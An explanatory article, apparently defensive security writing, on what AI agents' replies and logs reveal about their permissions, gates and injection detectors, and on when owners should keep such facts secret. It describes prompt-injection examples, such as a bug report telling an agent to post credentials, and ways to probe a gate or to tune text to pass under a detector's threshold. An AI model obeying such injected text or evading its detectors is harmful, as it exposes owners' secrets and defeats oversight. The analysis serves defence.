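# Information leakage from AI agents' outputs and logs about their permissions and defences

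## What an AI agent can reveal about its permissions and defences

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as file access, web requests or email to carry out tasks like repairing software or answering customers. Most agents can open only certain files and need a person's approval for some actions, while separate software watches for signs of attack. An agent's output and logs often contain clues to these limits. A reply may mention a folder that the agent cannot open, an error message may include the name of the filter that stopped a request, and a log may contain every rule in force. Information leakage occurs when an outsider learns anything about what the agent may do, where the system is weak or how its owners defend it, whether from an explicit statement or by inference.

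This concern is older than AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC 38* reproduces a US government control on operations security, which calls for organisations to protect "generally unclassified information" that would show an adversary their capabilities and intentions. Agents add a difficulty because they fluently describe their own workings to whoever asks, and anyone who can get text into an agent's input can try to steer what it writes.

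### The project agent and its parts

In an invented example, volunteers maintain a public software project, and anyone with an account can report a bug. The maintainers run an agent, the project agent, which reads each report and the project's files, runs the project's tests and posts a comment with its findings. They deny it access to one folder, which holds the credentials (passwords and access keys) for publishing new versions. An injection detector, a separate program that scores incoming text for signs of manipulation, checks every report before the agent reads it, and the system writes a log. GitHub, which hosts many such projects, offers a real system of this type. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says that the agent in that system holds no secrets and can only stage its comments and changes, which other software filters after the agent has finished. The project agent posts its comments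 directly.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a person "by calling tools in a loop". In one turn of the project agent's loop, the model has read a report about a crash and writes a request to open a file. Software outside the model opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. Each request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, here the file's path. The software around the model is the harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the system that "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results". The harness also holds the permissions, the checks and the log.

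A permission is a rule stating that the agent may perform an action, may do so only after asking, or may not do it. In the documentation of its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic calls these allow, ask and deny rules. Claude Code tries the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so a broad prohibition always beats a narrow exception. The enforcement gate is the part of the harness that allows or denies each tool call. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a harness of this design, writes the gate as a function:

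D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the current state of the session and P for the policy. The policy combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for a single run, user or host rules, preset modes and each tool's defaults, so a denial can come from any of these five sources.

An agent can have a tool without having permission for every use of it, but software often checks only whether the agent has the tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three agent-building toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools an agent has, but none, by default, checks the argument values of each call against a policy before running it. This matters because a call's danger often depends on its arguments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026)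 gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service run, which is routine unless the number is zero. The distinction also limits what a leak reveals, because an outsider who learns that the project agent can read files still does not know which files.

The gate is ordinary code because a model is easy to mislead. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in content the agent reads, written to make it act for an attacker. A stranger could file a bug report whose last paragraph tells the project agent to open the credentials folder and post what it finds. In Mellafe Zuvic's threat model, the attacker controls content but not the code of the harness, the tools or the policy. Controlling content is often sufficient to sway the model. In a sandbox test of 27 models, the twelve cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the fifteen flagship models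 at 0.189. A gate outside the model can still stop these attempts from having any effect.

A trace records each step of an agent's session: messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The project agent's log consists of its traces, the gate's decisions and the detector's scores.

The division between model and harness also affects what an agent can reveal in conversation, since a model can hardly repeat a local rule it has never read. According to Anthropic, when a rule in Claude Code denies an entire tool, the harness removes that tool from the model's context (the text the model works from). When a rule denies only certain uses, the tool stays in context and the harness blocks prohibited calls as the model makes them. The model then encounters the limit and may well mention it in its reply. Other designs give the model much more of this information. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes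 system instructions, the standing text a model reads with each request, as the place that defines an agent's capabilities, permissions and limitations.

### Security state

Security state is the set of facts about a system that would help an attacker plan. It covers the agent's permissions, known weaknesses, unpatched parts and defensive measures.

An agent's permissions show an attacker what it could be used for if hijacked. *Tool Definitions*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, explains that an adversary who knows the tools can see which actions are possible through the agent, which data stores it reaches and whether it can send data out, for example by email. The project agent can send data out by posting comments. An attacker may need no skill to learn this, as MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* lists asking the agent "What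 tools do you have access to?" as one method.

OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the published threat model of an open-source agent, rates the remaining risk from such questions as low because "tools are generally documented". This is fair for a list of tools. Anyone can see from the project agent's comments that it runs tests, so refusing to admit it would protect nothing. The rating does not carry over to narrower facts, such as which folders the gate blocks or which commands need no approval, because public documentation rarely covers how a particular owner has set up the agent.

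Information about an agent's security position goes out of date fastest. Suppose the project agent's test environment still uses an old archive-unpacking library with a published flaw, and the maintainers have put off the update. That fact is useful to an attacker until they install the new version, and of little use afterwards. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a wider term, *security posture*, which covers all the people, hardware, software and policies with which an organisation manages its defence. Some weaknesses in security position are public on purpose. In its documentation for the Copilot coding agent, GitHub states that the agent's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, that it does not cover certain add-on tool servers, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it. Customers who thought the firewall gave complete protection would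 presumably neglect other precautions.

Defensive measures are anything that blocks or monitors activity, such as the gate, the injection detector, the log and the people who read it. MITRE's *Security Software Discovery* records that intruders on ordinary computer systems try to list the defensive tools and sensors, and use that list to decide what to do next, including whether to fully infect the target. An attacker would guess that the project agent has an injection detector, but would find it much more useful to learn the score at which the detector blocks a report, or that a maintainer reads the log only on Mondays.

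### Credentials and personal data

Credentials give an attacker direct access. Anyone who holds the project's publishing key can publish a version, whatever the agent is allowed to do. MITRE therefore lists the theft of keys as a separate technique, *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, and notes that owners often leave keys in poorly protected settings files for convenience. The maintainers can also cancel a stolen key and issue a new one, but if an attacker learns that the agent may run a certain command, the maintainers can undo the damage only by removing that command, which the agent may need.

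Leaked security state does harm only when someone uses it, whereas leaked personal data harms the person it describes even if no attack follows. A list of the project agent's allowed commands contains no passwords or names, but it would still help an attacker choose what to write in a malicious report.

The categories can appear together in one line of text. MITRE's *CWE-200*, an entry on exposed information in a catalogue of software weaknesses, reproduces a database error message that contains a user name, the password and the full path of the file where the error arose. A filter that removes passwords would leave the path. Much of the existing protection for agents consists of similar filters. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which documents the system that resembles the project agent, describes checks that look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations before anything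 goes out. A comment revealing which folder the agent cannot open contains no secret and would probably pass unless the project's owners had written a rule against it. GitHub lets them add such rules, and its sample configuration includes a check for references to internal addresses.

### Stated facts, inferred facts and many observations

Some information about an agent's permissions and defences is explicit, so readers don't have to infer it. For example, if Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (a proposed change to the code) with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

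Readers can also infer an agent's permissions from output that doesn't state them. In the system GitHub describes, a link to an untrusted site is replaced with "(redacted)", so anyone who sees the cleaned text can conclude that the site is not on the list of allowed domains. The same list controls the agent's network access, so the reader also learns something about the firewall. MITRE gives the classic example of a login page that answers "unknown username" to one attempt and "incorrect password" to another. Neither message contains anything confidential, but a stranger who tries many names can learn which accounts exist. An agent's denials can reveal its rules in the same way.

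An agent's actions can leak information even when it says nothing. *AgentTell* (2026) measures what a website can infer from the actions of an agent that browses it. The paper studies personal data, but its method also suits security state. It scores leakage only from the website's own record of the agent's actions, and separately counts the final replies in which an agent assured its user that it had disclosed nothing. An agent's assurances about itself are poor evidence either way. Owners should also check whether their supplier has considered this route, because some suppliers may not cover it. GitHub, for example, excludes side channels (indirect signals such as timing) from its threat model.

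Facts that reveal little individually can reveal more when combined. According to NIST's definition of *data aggregation*, compiled information may benefit an adversary and may deserve a higher classification than its parts. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives a medical example in which several specialist agents share a workspace. Someone who sees only the order in which the agents start (radiology, cardiology, pathology) can guess the category of the diagnosis without opening the patient's record.

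Suppose the project agent's gate has a list of 20 commands, each either allowed or denied. There are 2²⁰ possible lists, a little over a million. A probe is a request made to learn from the response, and one that shows whether a command ran settles one entry and halves the number of possible lists. Twenty probes are therefore enough to reveal the whole list, although no single answer looks like a breach. Fewer may be enough in a system like Claude Code, where a single rule can cover every command of one program.

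### Who is watching

How much an outsider can learn depends on what access they have to the agent. The user, who gives the agent its task, sees its replies, denials and requests for approval. The project agent's user is a maintainer, who has every reason to know its limits, but the user of a shop's customer-service agent is a stranger and possibly the attacker. Users can also add security information to the trace. Anthropic explains that when a Claude Code user refuses an action and types a comment, the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason for the denial. A comment such as "No, that server holds our backups" then becomes part of the trace.

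People who write content for a project, such as strangers who file bug reports, reach the agent only when it reads what they wrote. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sorts such content by how much the project trusts it, from changes that maintainers have merged, through the work of members and outside contributors, down to content from anonymous newcomers and blocked users. The owner can set a minimum trust level, and the agent does not see content below it.

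People with access to logs see the most. They include developers, any intruder who gets into the storage, and possibly the staff of an outside company that stores the logs. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* records every call, the decision on it, and an identifier that links it to the rest of the session. Google warns that application logs may store entire interactions, including data that the agent's tools retrieved. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, stored reasoning also exposes which tools depend on which and how the system makes its decisions.

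The public sees whatever the owners or the agent publish: comments, documentation, release notes, and sometimes the agent's settings file. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* lists the settings file as something attackers collect.

| Observer of the project agent | Sees directly | Could work out |
|---|---|---|
| User (a maintainer) | Replies, denials, requests for approval | That something screens the reports, if the agent never mentions one of them |
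| Author of a report | The agent's comment, or silence, and the delay | That the agent runs tests; that a filter exists, if certain wordings never get an answer |
| Reader of the log | Every tool call, gate decision and detector score | Most of the permissions; the score at which the detector blocks; the old library, from version numbers in test output |
| The public | All comments, documentation, release notes, any published settings | What the agent does with each type of report; when the maintainers updated the library |

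One person can fit several rows of the table. For example, anyone who files a report on a public project can also read the agent's comments on everyone else's reports, and can file another from a second account.

Prompt injection makes the rows even less distinct. GitHub points out that a hijacked agent with a command-line tool can read configuration files and workflow logs, then hide what it finds in public comments. If the project agent's permission to read files includes its own log, a stranger whose injected report gets past the detector can see what the log's readers see.

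## Deciding which security facts to keep secret

The maintainers of the project agent could try to hide everything an observer might work out about it, or they could publish most of it and rely on the gate. Well-known sayings support both choices. Programmers and cryptographers say "there is no security through obscurity", meaning that a defence is bad if it works only while nobody understands it. Soldiers and intelligence officers prefer the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a US law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, built a model to explain when each saying holds. *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), which announced the model to a mailing list for security researchers, calls both sayings "often wrong".

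### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, translate the one now called Kerckhoffs's principle: a system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Claude Shannon later shortened it to "The enemy knows the system being used." A designer who follows either version assumes that attackers have the full design and builds a system that stays secure anyway.

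The principle still allows keys to be secret. A modern cipher combines a public method with a key, a long random number that each user keeps private. A thief who gets one user's key can read only that user's messages, and the user can make a new key in seconds. If security depended on a secret method, one leak would expose everyone, and the designers would have to invent another cipher.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, added an argument for keys in CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire. When a key is random, its owner can calculate how many guesses an attacker needs, but nobody can calculate how long an attacker will take to guess a method. The project agent's list of 20 commands has as many possible versions as a random key of 20 binary digits, but an attacker can discover the list with twenty probes by testing each entry separately. Guessing the key takes about half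 a million tries on average because a nearly correct guess doesn't help the attacker. That is still too few to be secure, so real keys are much longer.

Felten thought the military relied more on secrecy because it had fewer options, not because it held different beliefs. Nobody can encrypt a troopship, so its route has to stay secret. Gene Spafford, who helped to popularise the saying about obscurity in the early 1990s, also defended a limited use of secrecy in CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*. Hidden details make an attacker do more work, and the attacker's probing can give the defender early warning. Spafford objected to secrecy as the main protection because little or no protection remains once the secret is out. An attacker who finds the secret without being noticed can also keep using it for as long as the owner believes it is safe.

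### Swire's model

In his early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire imagines a homeowner who digs a pit in the garden path and covers it with leaves. A trespasser who has never used the path may well fall in. Anyone who jumps clear, or sees a companion fall, will avoid the pit next time and can tell others where it is. The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on how well it works on a newcomer, how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, how easily they share what they learn, and how easily the homeowner can move the pit.

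By most of these criteria, secrecy is poorly suited to a firewall sold to thousands of companies. An attacker can send it thousands of probes with almost no effort, tell when one gets through, and publish the finding. Secrecy suits an electricity grid better. An attacker who has to disable several control centres in the right order cannot rehearse the whole attack, so hidden links between the centres may still surprise them.

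If a defender fills in old pits and digs new ones at random, attackers can't use what they learned from earlier attacks. Changing a password has the same effect. But changes take effort, can confuse legitimate users, and may leave the defence weaker than before. Swire advises changing a defence whenever the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance. People who fall into a pit know about it, but they can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing unless the owner publishes the pictures. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. It made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, and so went on reading German messages. Swire concludes that openness may suit firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion detection, the software that looks for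 signs of an attack. The project agent has both kinds of defence. Attackers can learn about its gate because a denied tool call often shows in the agent's comment, but they learn nothing from its log unless the project publishes it.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) combines these ideas with the benefit to defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, disclosure helps attackers when it reveals a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It helps defenders when it teaches them how to fix a weakness or alerts more of them to it. Swire named the four combinations, which the table illustrates with facts about the project agent.

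| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: the code of a gate that many projects use | Public domain: the fact that the agent runs tests |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a new flaw in that gate, which every project must fix | Military: the day on which a maintainer reads the log |

Whether to keep a weakness secret depends largely on whether the defenders can talk to each other in private. An army can identify its own members and order them to change a defence, so publishing the weakness does little to help. A company whose software runs on millions of machines cannot warn honest users without also informing attackers, and it cannot order anyone to install a fix. The project's few maintainers can coordinate changes to their own settings privately, as an army can, but the supplier of their harness faces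 the same constraints as the software company.

The model covers only security, but owners have other reasons for secrecy. In the 2001 draft, Swire argued that government agencies and companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society. Swire (2005), in *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, separated security motives from competitive ones and found that they did not match the usual division between open-source and proprietary camps. Open-source security experts use hidden firewalls, and makers of proprietary software disclose a great deal when they want their product to become a standard. A supplier that refuses to describe an agent's safeguards "for security reasons" may be protecting a product from competitors, so a customer can reasonably ask which attack the secrecy prevents.

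### Objections from Aitel and Shostack

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, thought the comparisons with the physical world were worthless. In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) called the paper "academic fluff" and pointed out that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has broken into their computer. He also attacked Swire's example of a program with twelve routes into its code, eleven of them trapped so that a wrong choice freezes the program for good. Swire had written that an attacker with only one copy would find this too risky. Aitel replied that an attacker who holds a copy can reset it after every failure and so try all twelve routes.

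Swire (2004), in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, accepted that information, unlike chairs, can be copied, but doubted that this changes everything. Computer systems usually face many attacks, which attackers learn from and discuss, but some physical places face the same conditions. Replying to an objection about his frozen program example, he said that an attacker may lack continuous access to software running on somebody else's machine, though he conceded that he could have written the example better. He also argued that the objection supported his view, since it too depended on the number of attempts.

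Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, did not accept the compliment. He used "attacking" a program to mean analysing a copy for flaws on his own computer, which is quite different from attacking a live system. He mentioned web applications as one of the few cases in which researchers have to study a program they do not host.

An agent that someone else runs is another such case, and Aitel's distinction helps show which of its secrets can last. Anyone can download an open-source harness or detector and study it at home, unseen, for as long as they like. The project's settings exist only on the maintainers' systems. To learn them, an outsider must file reports and watch what happens, and the maintainers can count the reports. Secrecy therefore protects local settings better than it protects the design of a widely available tool. Barry Fitzgerald, another reader of the list, used the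 principles of free software to draw a similar distinction. The best-known free software licence requires programmers to share a program's code with the people they distribute it to, but private changes can stay private.

Aitel also complained that the paper never defines when secrecy is "effective" and offers no way to test its claims. Swire had already made a modest case for the model to other critics in *Security & Obscurity: physical-world analogies* (2004), arguing that managers and officials have to decide every day what to disclose and that the model gives them an approximation. Aitel's complaint is still fair. The model shows whether each factor favours secrecy or disclosure, but not by how much, and Swire acknowledged in 2005 that an actual decision depends on those amounts.

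In *Swire on Disclosure*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack liked Swire's paper but thought that L, Swire's letter for how much an attacker learns from each attack, was much harder to estimate than Swire allowed. He warned that a defender who sets L too low will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that an attacker needs weeks to work something out. He also disputed Swire's claim that supporters of open source assume attackers already know everything relevant, arguing that attackers need only enough to get started. In a comment below the post, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate and added that if partial knowledge is enough for attackers, defenders have less reason to withhold the rest.

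### What the security field's experience implies for AI

Hall and colleagues ask what AI developers can learn from these debates. They grant that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to obscurity partly because owners come to rely on it, and partly because designs that outsiders never examine tend to get worse over time. As evidence, they point to organisations that used to publish "anonymised" records, such as Netflix viewing histories, in the belief that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers had voiced doubts for years, but practice changed only after some of them showed that they could identify individuals, and by then the data could not be withdrawn.

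Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI. Developers should state what a system does and does not protect against, which is the case for publishing threat models. They should invite outsiders to look for faults, and agree in advance on a staged process in which the developer learns of a flaw before the public does. And because ordinary users cannot judge AI systems and often cannot avoid them, society needs institutions that can judge on their behalf. Hall and colleagues add that many AI companies' terms of service still forbid or discourage the necessary research. None of this requires an owner to publish "every last detail of a system". They also cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly.

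These lessons from ordinary software apply almost unchanged to a gate, which is itself ordinary software with rules that its owner can list. They are harder to apply to a detector. Hall and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. They accept that disclosing the scores an AI system uses to make decisions can make those scores easier to game, and they know of no good parallel in security research. Swire's treatment of intrusion detection seems to be at least a partial parallel, since software that recognises attacks by their appearance also becomes less useful when attackers know what it looks for.

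### What happened when people published software flaws

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra measured the effect of full disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells everybody at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker or security companies, so that a correction can be ready before the public hears. In an article for LSE Business Review, they explain that they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. According to *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Bhattacharya's course summary of their paper, the alerts came from the clients of a security service in 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They estimated how fast attacks on each flaw spread, how likely a firm was to suffer its first attack on any given day,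 and the total number of attacks.

Their journal paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), reports that full disclosure made attacks begin earlier, spread faster and reach more firms. The effect was greater when people reported many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers choose times when defenders are busy. The total number of attacks stayed about the same, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra think they ended sooner because full disclosure also led defenders to install protections earlier, and attackers drop an attack once it stops working.

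Ransbotham and Mitra do not conclude that limited disclosure is better, and their figures don't show whether it is. An alert usually records an attempt rather than a break-in, so the damage could change while the number of alerts stayed the same. The firms were also paying a company to watch their systems. Volunteers who update their software when they find time would get the early attacks without the quick protection, and Ransbotham and Mitra warn that less sophisticated groups may bear more of the burden.

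Other studies suggest that the timing of the patch matters as much as the publication of the flaw. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure* found that published flaws with a patch attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws without one. A likely reason is that a patch shows attackers what was wrong, and many users are slow to install it. But when the researchers allowed for the time since publication, patching a known flaw reduced attacks. Publishing a working attack before any patch exists looks much worse. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* describes research in which this happened about a third of the time and gave attackers a 98-day advantage over defenders.

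### Four questions to ask of any fact

These arguments lead to four questions that an owner can ask of any fact about a system, in the following order. The first is Kerckhoffs's and the rest come from Swire's variables, though Swire did not arrange them this way.

1. Does the defence fail if an attacker knows the fact? If so, the fact is either a key, which the owner should guard and be ready to replace, or a weakness, which the owner should repair. Hiding a weakness only buys time for the repair.
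2. Can a cheap probe reveal it anyway? If so, an owner who hides it gains little, and should plan as if attackers already knew. The cost of a probe includes the risk that the owner notices.
3. How fast can the owner change it? A setting that takes a minute to change can become secret again after a leak. A fact that takes months to change stays known.
4. Who else needs it? People who rely on the system, or who have the same weakness in their own, may need the fact to protect themselves. If the owner can reach them privately, a private message is enough.

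It matters that owners consider the harm a leaked fact could do before they consider how hard it would be to discover, because they often start with the second question. If a fact seems hard to discover, they feel safe and never ask what would happen if somebody discovered it.

### The test applied to the project agent

Suppose the gate allows the project agent to run the project's tests without asking anyone. Even if strangers know this, the gate still blocks everything outside its rules. If the knowledge alone would let a stranger do serious harm, for example because the test command runs any code attached to a report, the permission is too broad and the maintainers should narrow it. The agent's comments already reveal this permission, and a stranger can test whether any other command is allowed by filing a bug report. The maintainers could remove the test command in a minute, but then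 the agent could not do its job. Contributors also write better reports if they know which tests will run. Given all this, the maintainers have no reason to hide the permission. The full list of allowed commands is less useful to contributors, so the maintainers need not publish it, but they should choose its entries on the assumption that strangers will work it out.

Whether to keep the detector's threshold secret is a closer call. Suppose the detector scores each report from 1 to 100 and blocks those that score 80 or more. An attacker who has no copy of the detector can do little with the number 80. One who has a copy can score drafts privately and reword them until they score 79, which is the gaming that Hall and colleagues describe. That attacker could also find the threshold by filing reports with known scores and noting which ones get an answer. Seven reports would be enough to identify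 one value out of a hundred. Attackers without a copy would never learn the threshold this way, but they would learn which wordings get through, which is all they need, as Shostack argued. In both cases the probing leaves a series of odd reports in the log, which is the early warning that Spafford had in mind.

The threshold is easy to change, within limits. Moving it from 80 to 75 defeats a text written to score 79, but it also blocks more genuine reports. Swire advises varying defences at random, but if the detector drew a new threshold for every report, an attacker could file the same text repeatedly until it passed. Changing the threshold once a week avoids this. Outsiders have little need to know the threshold. To decide whether to trust the detector, they need to know how often it misses attacks and how often it blocks genuine reports, and the maintainers can give those rates without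 revealing the threshold. The maintainers should keep the threshold secret but not rely on its secrecy. If it leaks, the damage depends on how many other defences an attacker must still get past.

The old archive-unpacking library gives the clearest answer to the opening question. Its flaw is public, so the maintainers are hiding only their delay in updating it. An attacker who does not know about the delay can still attach a malicious archive to a report and see what happens, and version numbers in the agent's comments may make even that test unnecessary. Secrecy therefore protects the maintainers only from attackers who do not try. They should install the new version, which is quick, and say nothing about the delay until they have done so. Nobody else needs to know in the meantime, because the library's makers have already warned its other users.

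The answer changes if the maintainers discover a flaw in the harness, which other projects also use. Many strangers then need the information, and the maintainers cannot reach them all privately. They should tell the harness's supplier first, wait for a fix, and then publish. The results on published flaws support that order, and the 98-day advantage shows the harm of releasing a working attack first.

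The fourth fact is that the maintainers keep a log and someone reads it. The log still works when people know about it, and knowing may deter some of them. It also stores what strangers write, so they have a fair claim to know that it exists. Swire's article lists both deterrence and accountability among the reasons for openness. But someone who knows what the log misses, or that a maintainer reads it only on Mondays, can act outside its coverage or between readings. An ordinary probe does not reveal these details, because the log sends no reply, and the maintainers can change the reading day whenever they like. They should therefore announce the log but keep its coverage and timetable private.

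Maintainers who keep their timetable for reading the log secret can still reveal it by how they react. If they always remove suspicious accounts on Monday afternoons, an attacker with a few spare accounts will soon notice. The British had the same problem after decoding the Zimmermann telegram, and solved it by finding another explanation for how they knew its contents. The maintainers can solve it more easily by reading the log on different days.

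## Calculating the cost of disclosing one defence

An owner can use the four questions above to decide whether to hide a fact, but not to calculate how much security would be lost by disclosing it. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) calculated that loss for a very small disclosure, in which attackers learn only whether an image classifier has a defence. The loss was usually a fraction of a percentage point, and it comes from a restriction that a real defender could ignore.

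### The experiment

An image classifier is a model that names what a picture shows. Attackers can fool one by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice. An attacker who can't examine the target classifier can prepare the picture on a similar model of their own, called the surrogate, and then send it to the target once. Developers can harden a classifier against such pictures, for instance through special training. The defender therefore chooses between a defended and an undefended target, and the attacker between a defended and an undefended surrogate.

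Fenaux and colleagues tested nine published attacks on 181 classifiers, using 18 as surrogates, on which the attack pictures were prepared, and the rest as targets. Each classifier was trained on one of two public picture collections, CIFAR10 (10 categories) or ImageNet (1,000 categories). Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Averaged over the nine attacks, undefended ImageNet targets misclassified 57.43% of the pictures prepared on undefended surrogates, but only about 32% of those prepared on the better defended surrogates. Matching made much less difference against defended targets, where a typical defended surrogate produced 32.56% errors and an undefended one 30.04%.

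The cost of disclosure is easiest to follow for a single attack. VNI-FGSM was among the strongest against defended targets, and on ImageNet it caused these percentages of errors:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker wants a high number and the defender wants a low one. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses.

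### When the attacker knows the choice

In leader-follower play, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. If the defender announces an undefended target, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate and gets 58.16. If the defender announces a defended target, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and gets 36.41. The defender therefore picks the defended target.

In simultaneous play, neither side knows the other's choice when making its own, even if one moves earlier. No fixed pair of choices is stable. An attacker who expects a defended target uses a defended surrogate, but the defender would then do better with an undefended target, which lowers the attacker's result from 36.41 to 34.84. An attacker who expects that change would use an undefended surrogate and get 58.16, so the defender would return to the defended target.

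The defender can escape this circle by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of running the undefended target. The attacker's average payoff is then

undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The attacker will use whichever surrogate pays more. When q is small, that is the defended one, and its payoff falls as q rises. When q is large, it is the undefended one, and its payoff climbs steeply. The defender does best where the two are equal:

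29.72q = 6.40, so q = 0.2153

At that point both surrogates yield 36.07. By the same method, the attacker should use the undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. Neither side can do better by changing its own odds alone, so these odds are a mixed equilibrium.

Announcing a fixed choice therefore raises the defender's error rate by 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points, or 34 more errors in every 10,000 attacked pictures. This figure depends on which errors are counted. The payoffs include pictures that the target would have misclassified without any attack, and hardening makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Without an attack, the undefended ImageNet models got 24.22% wrong and the defended ones 28.34%. If the defender counts only the errors that VNI-FGSM adds, the defended target is better whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender would always run it and announcing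 the defence would add no errors.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the comparison for all nine attacks on both CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Disclosure raised the defender's error rate in 11 of the 18 pairs, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. It made no difference in the other seven, because the defender's best strategy under secrecy was already to make the same choice every time. For example, when the attacker used VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate on CIFAR10, the defended target had an error rate of 29.47% and the undefended one 29.82%, so the defender had no reason to drop the defence. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

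Disclosure does the defender little harm, partly because the secret is easy to guess. Even at the ImageNet equilibrium for VNI-FGSM, the defender runs the defended model 78% of the time, so an attacker who assumes a defence is usually right. Attackers gained far more from practising on defended surrogate models than from disclosure. Most earlier tests had used only undefended surrogates, and adding defended ones raised the attacker's expected payoff by 12.58 points on CIFAR10 and 4.22 on ImageNet.

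### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

Fenaux and colleagues let the open defender announce only a fixed choice, which they call a pure commitment. They point out that under this rule disclosure can never leave the defender better off than secrecy. But a defender could also announce the odds: "we send 21.53% of pictures to the undefended model, and we pick them at random". An attacker who reads this can work out what each surrogate will pay:

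undefended surrogate: 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 36.07

defended surrogate: 0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07

The attacker gains nothing from knowing the exact policy. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options, a player who must reveal the odds first can guarantee as good an average result as one who keeps them secret. All 11 costs would therefore disappear if the defender published the right odds, provided that nobody could tell in advance which model would handle a given picture. This is similar to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the odds as the public method and each draw as the secret key.

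The draw needs good protection. If attackers always knew which model they faced, they would match it every time and get

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09

That is 4.68 points worse for the defender than announcing a permanent defence. Randomising is 0.34 points better when the draw stays secret, so it is worthwhile only if attackers learn the draw less than about one time in fifteen. A defender who doubts the draw will stay that secret should run the defended model all the time and announce it.

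The maintainers of the project agent might face a similar choice if they had two injection detectors that catch different kinds of manipulation. They could pick one at random for each report and publish the odds, but they would then have to keep each pick secret. If one detector took noticeably longer to answer, the delay before the agent's comment would reveal which one they had used.

The maintainers would also have to deal with repeated attempts, which the classifier game leaves out. Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who sends each picture once, and they measure the average result. On the project agent, repeated reports would defeat a random pick just as they would defeat a random threshold. Picking a detector each week would not help, because an attacker could use one report to find out which detector was running and another to exploit it. Running both detectors on every report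 avoids the problem but causes more false alarms. The theorem still holds, but it applies to the game as actually played, so the maintainers would have to include repeated attempts in the payoffs before calculating any odds.

The experiments also used image classifiers, which are very different from agents that read text and call tools. The researchers describe their result as a sign of a more general conflict between transparency and security, but they tested only one kind of attack and one kind of secret. Their calculation is useful to an owner who can measure the four payoffs, but the figure of 0.34 does not show how much the project would lose by admitting that it has a detector.

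### Attackers who can stay away

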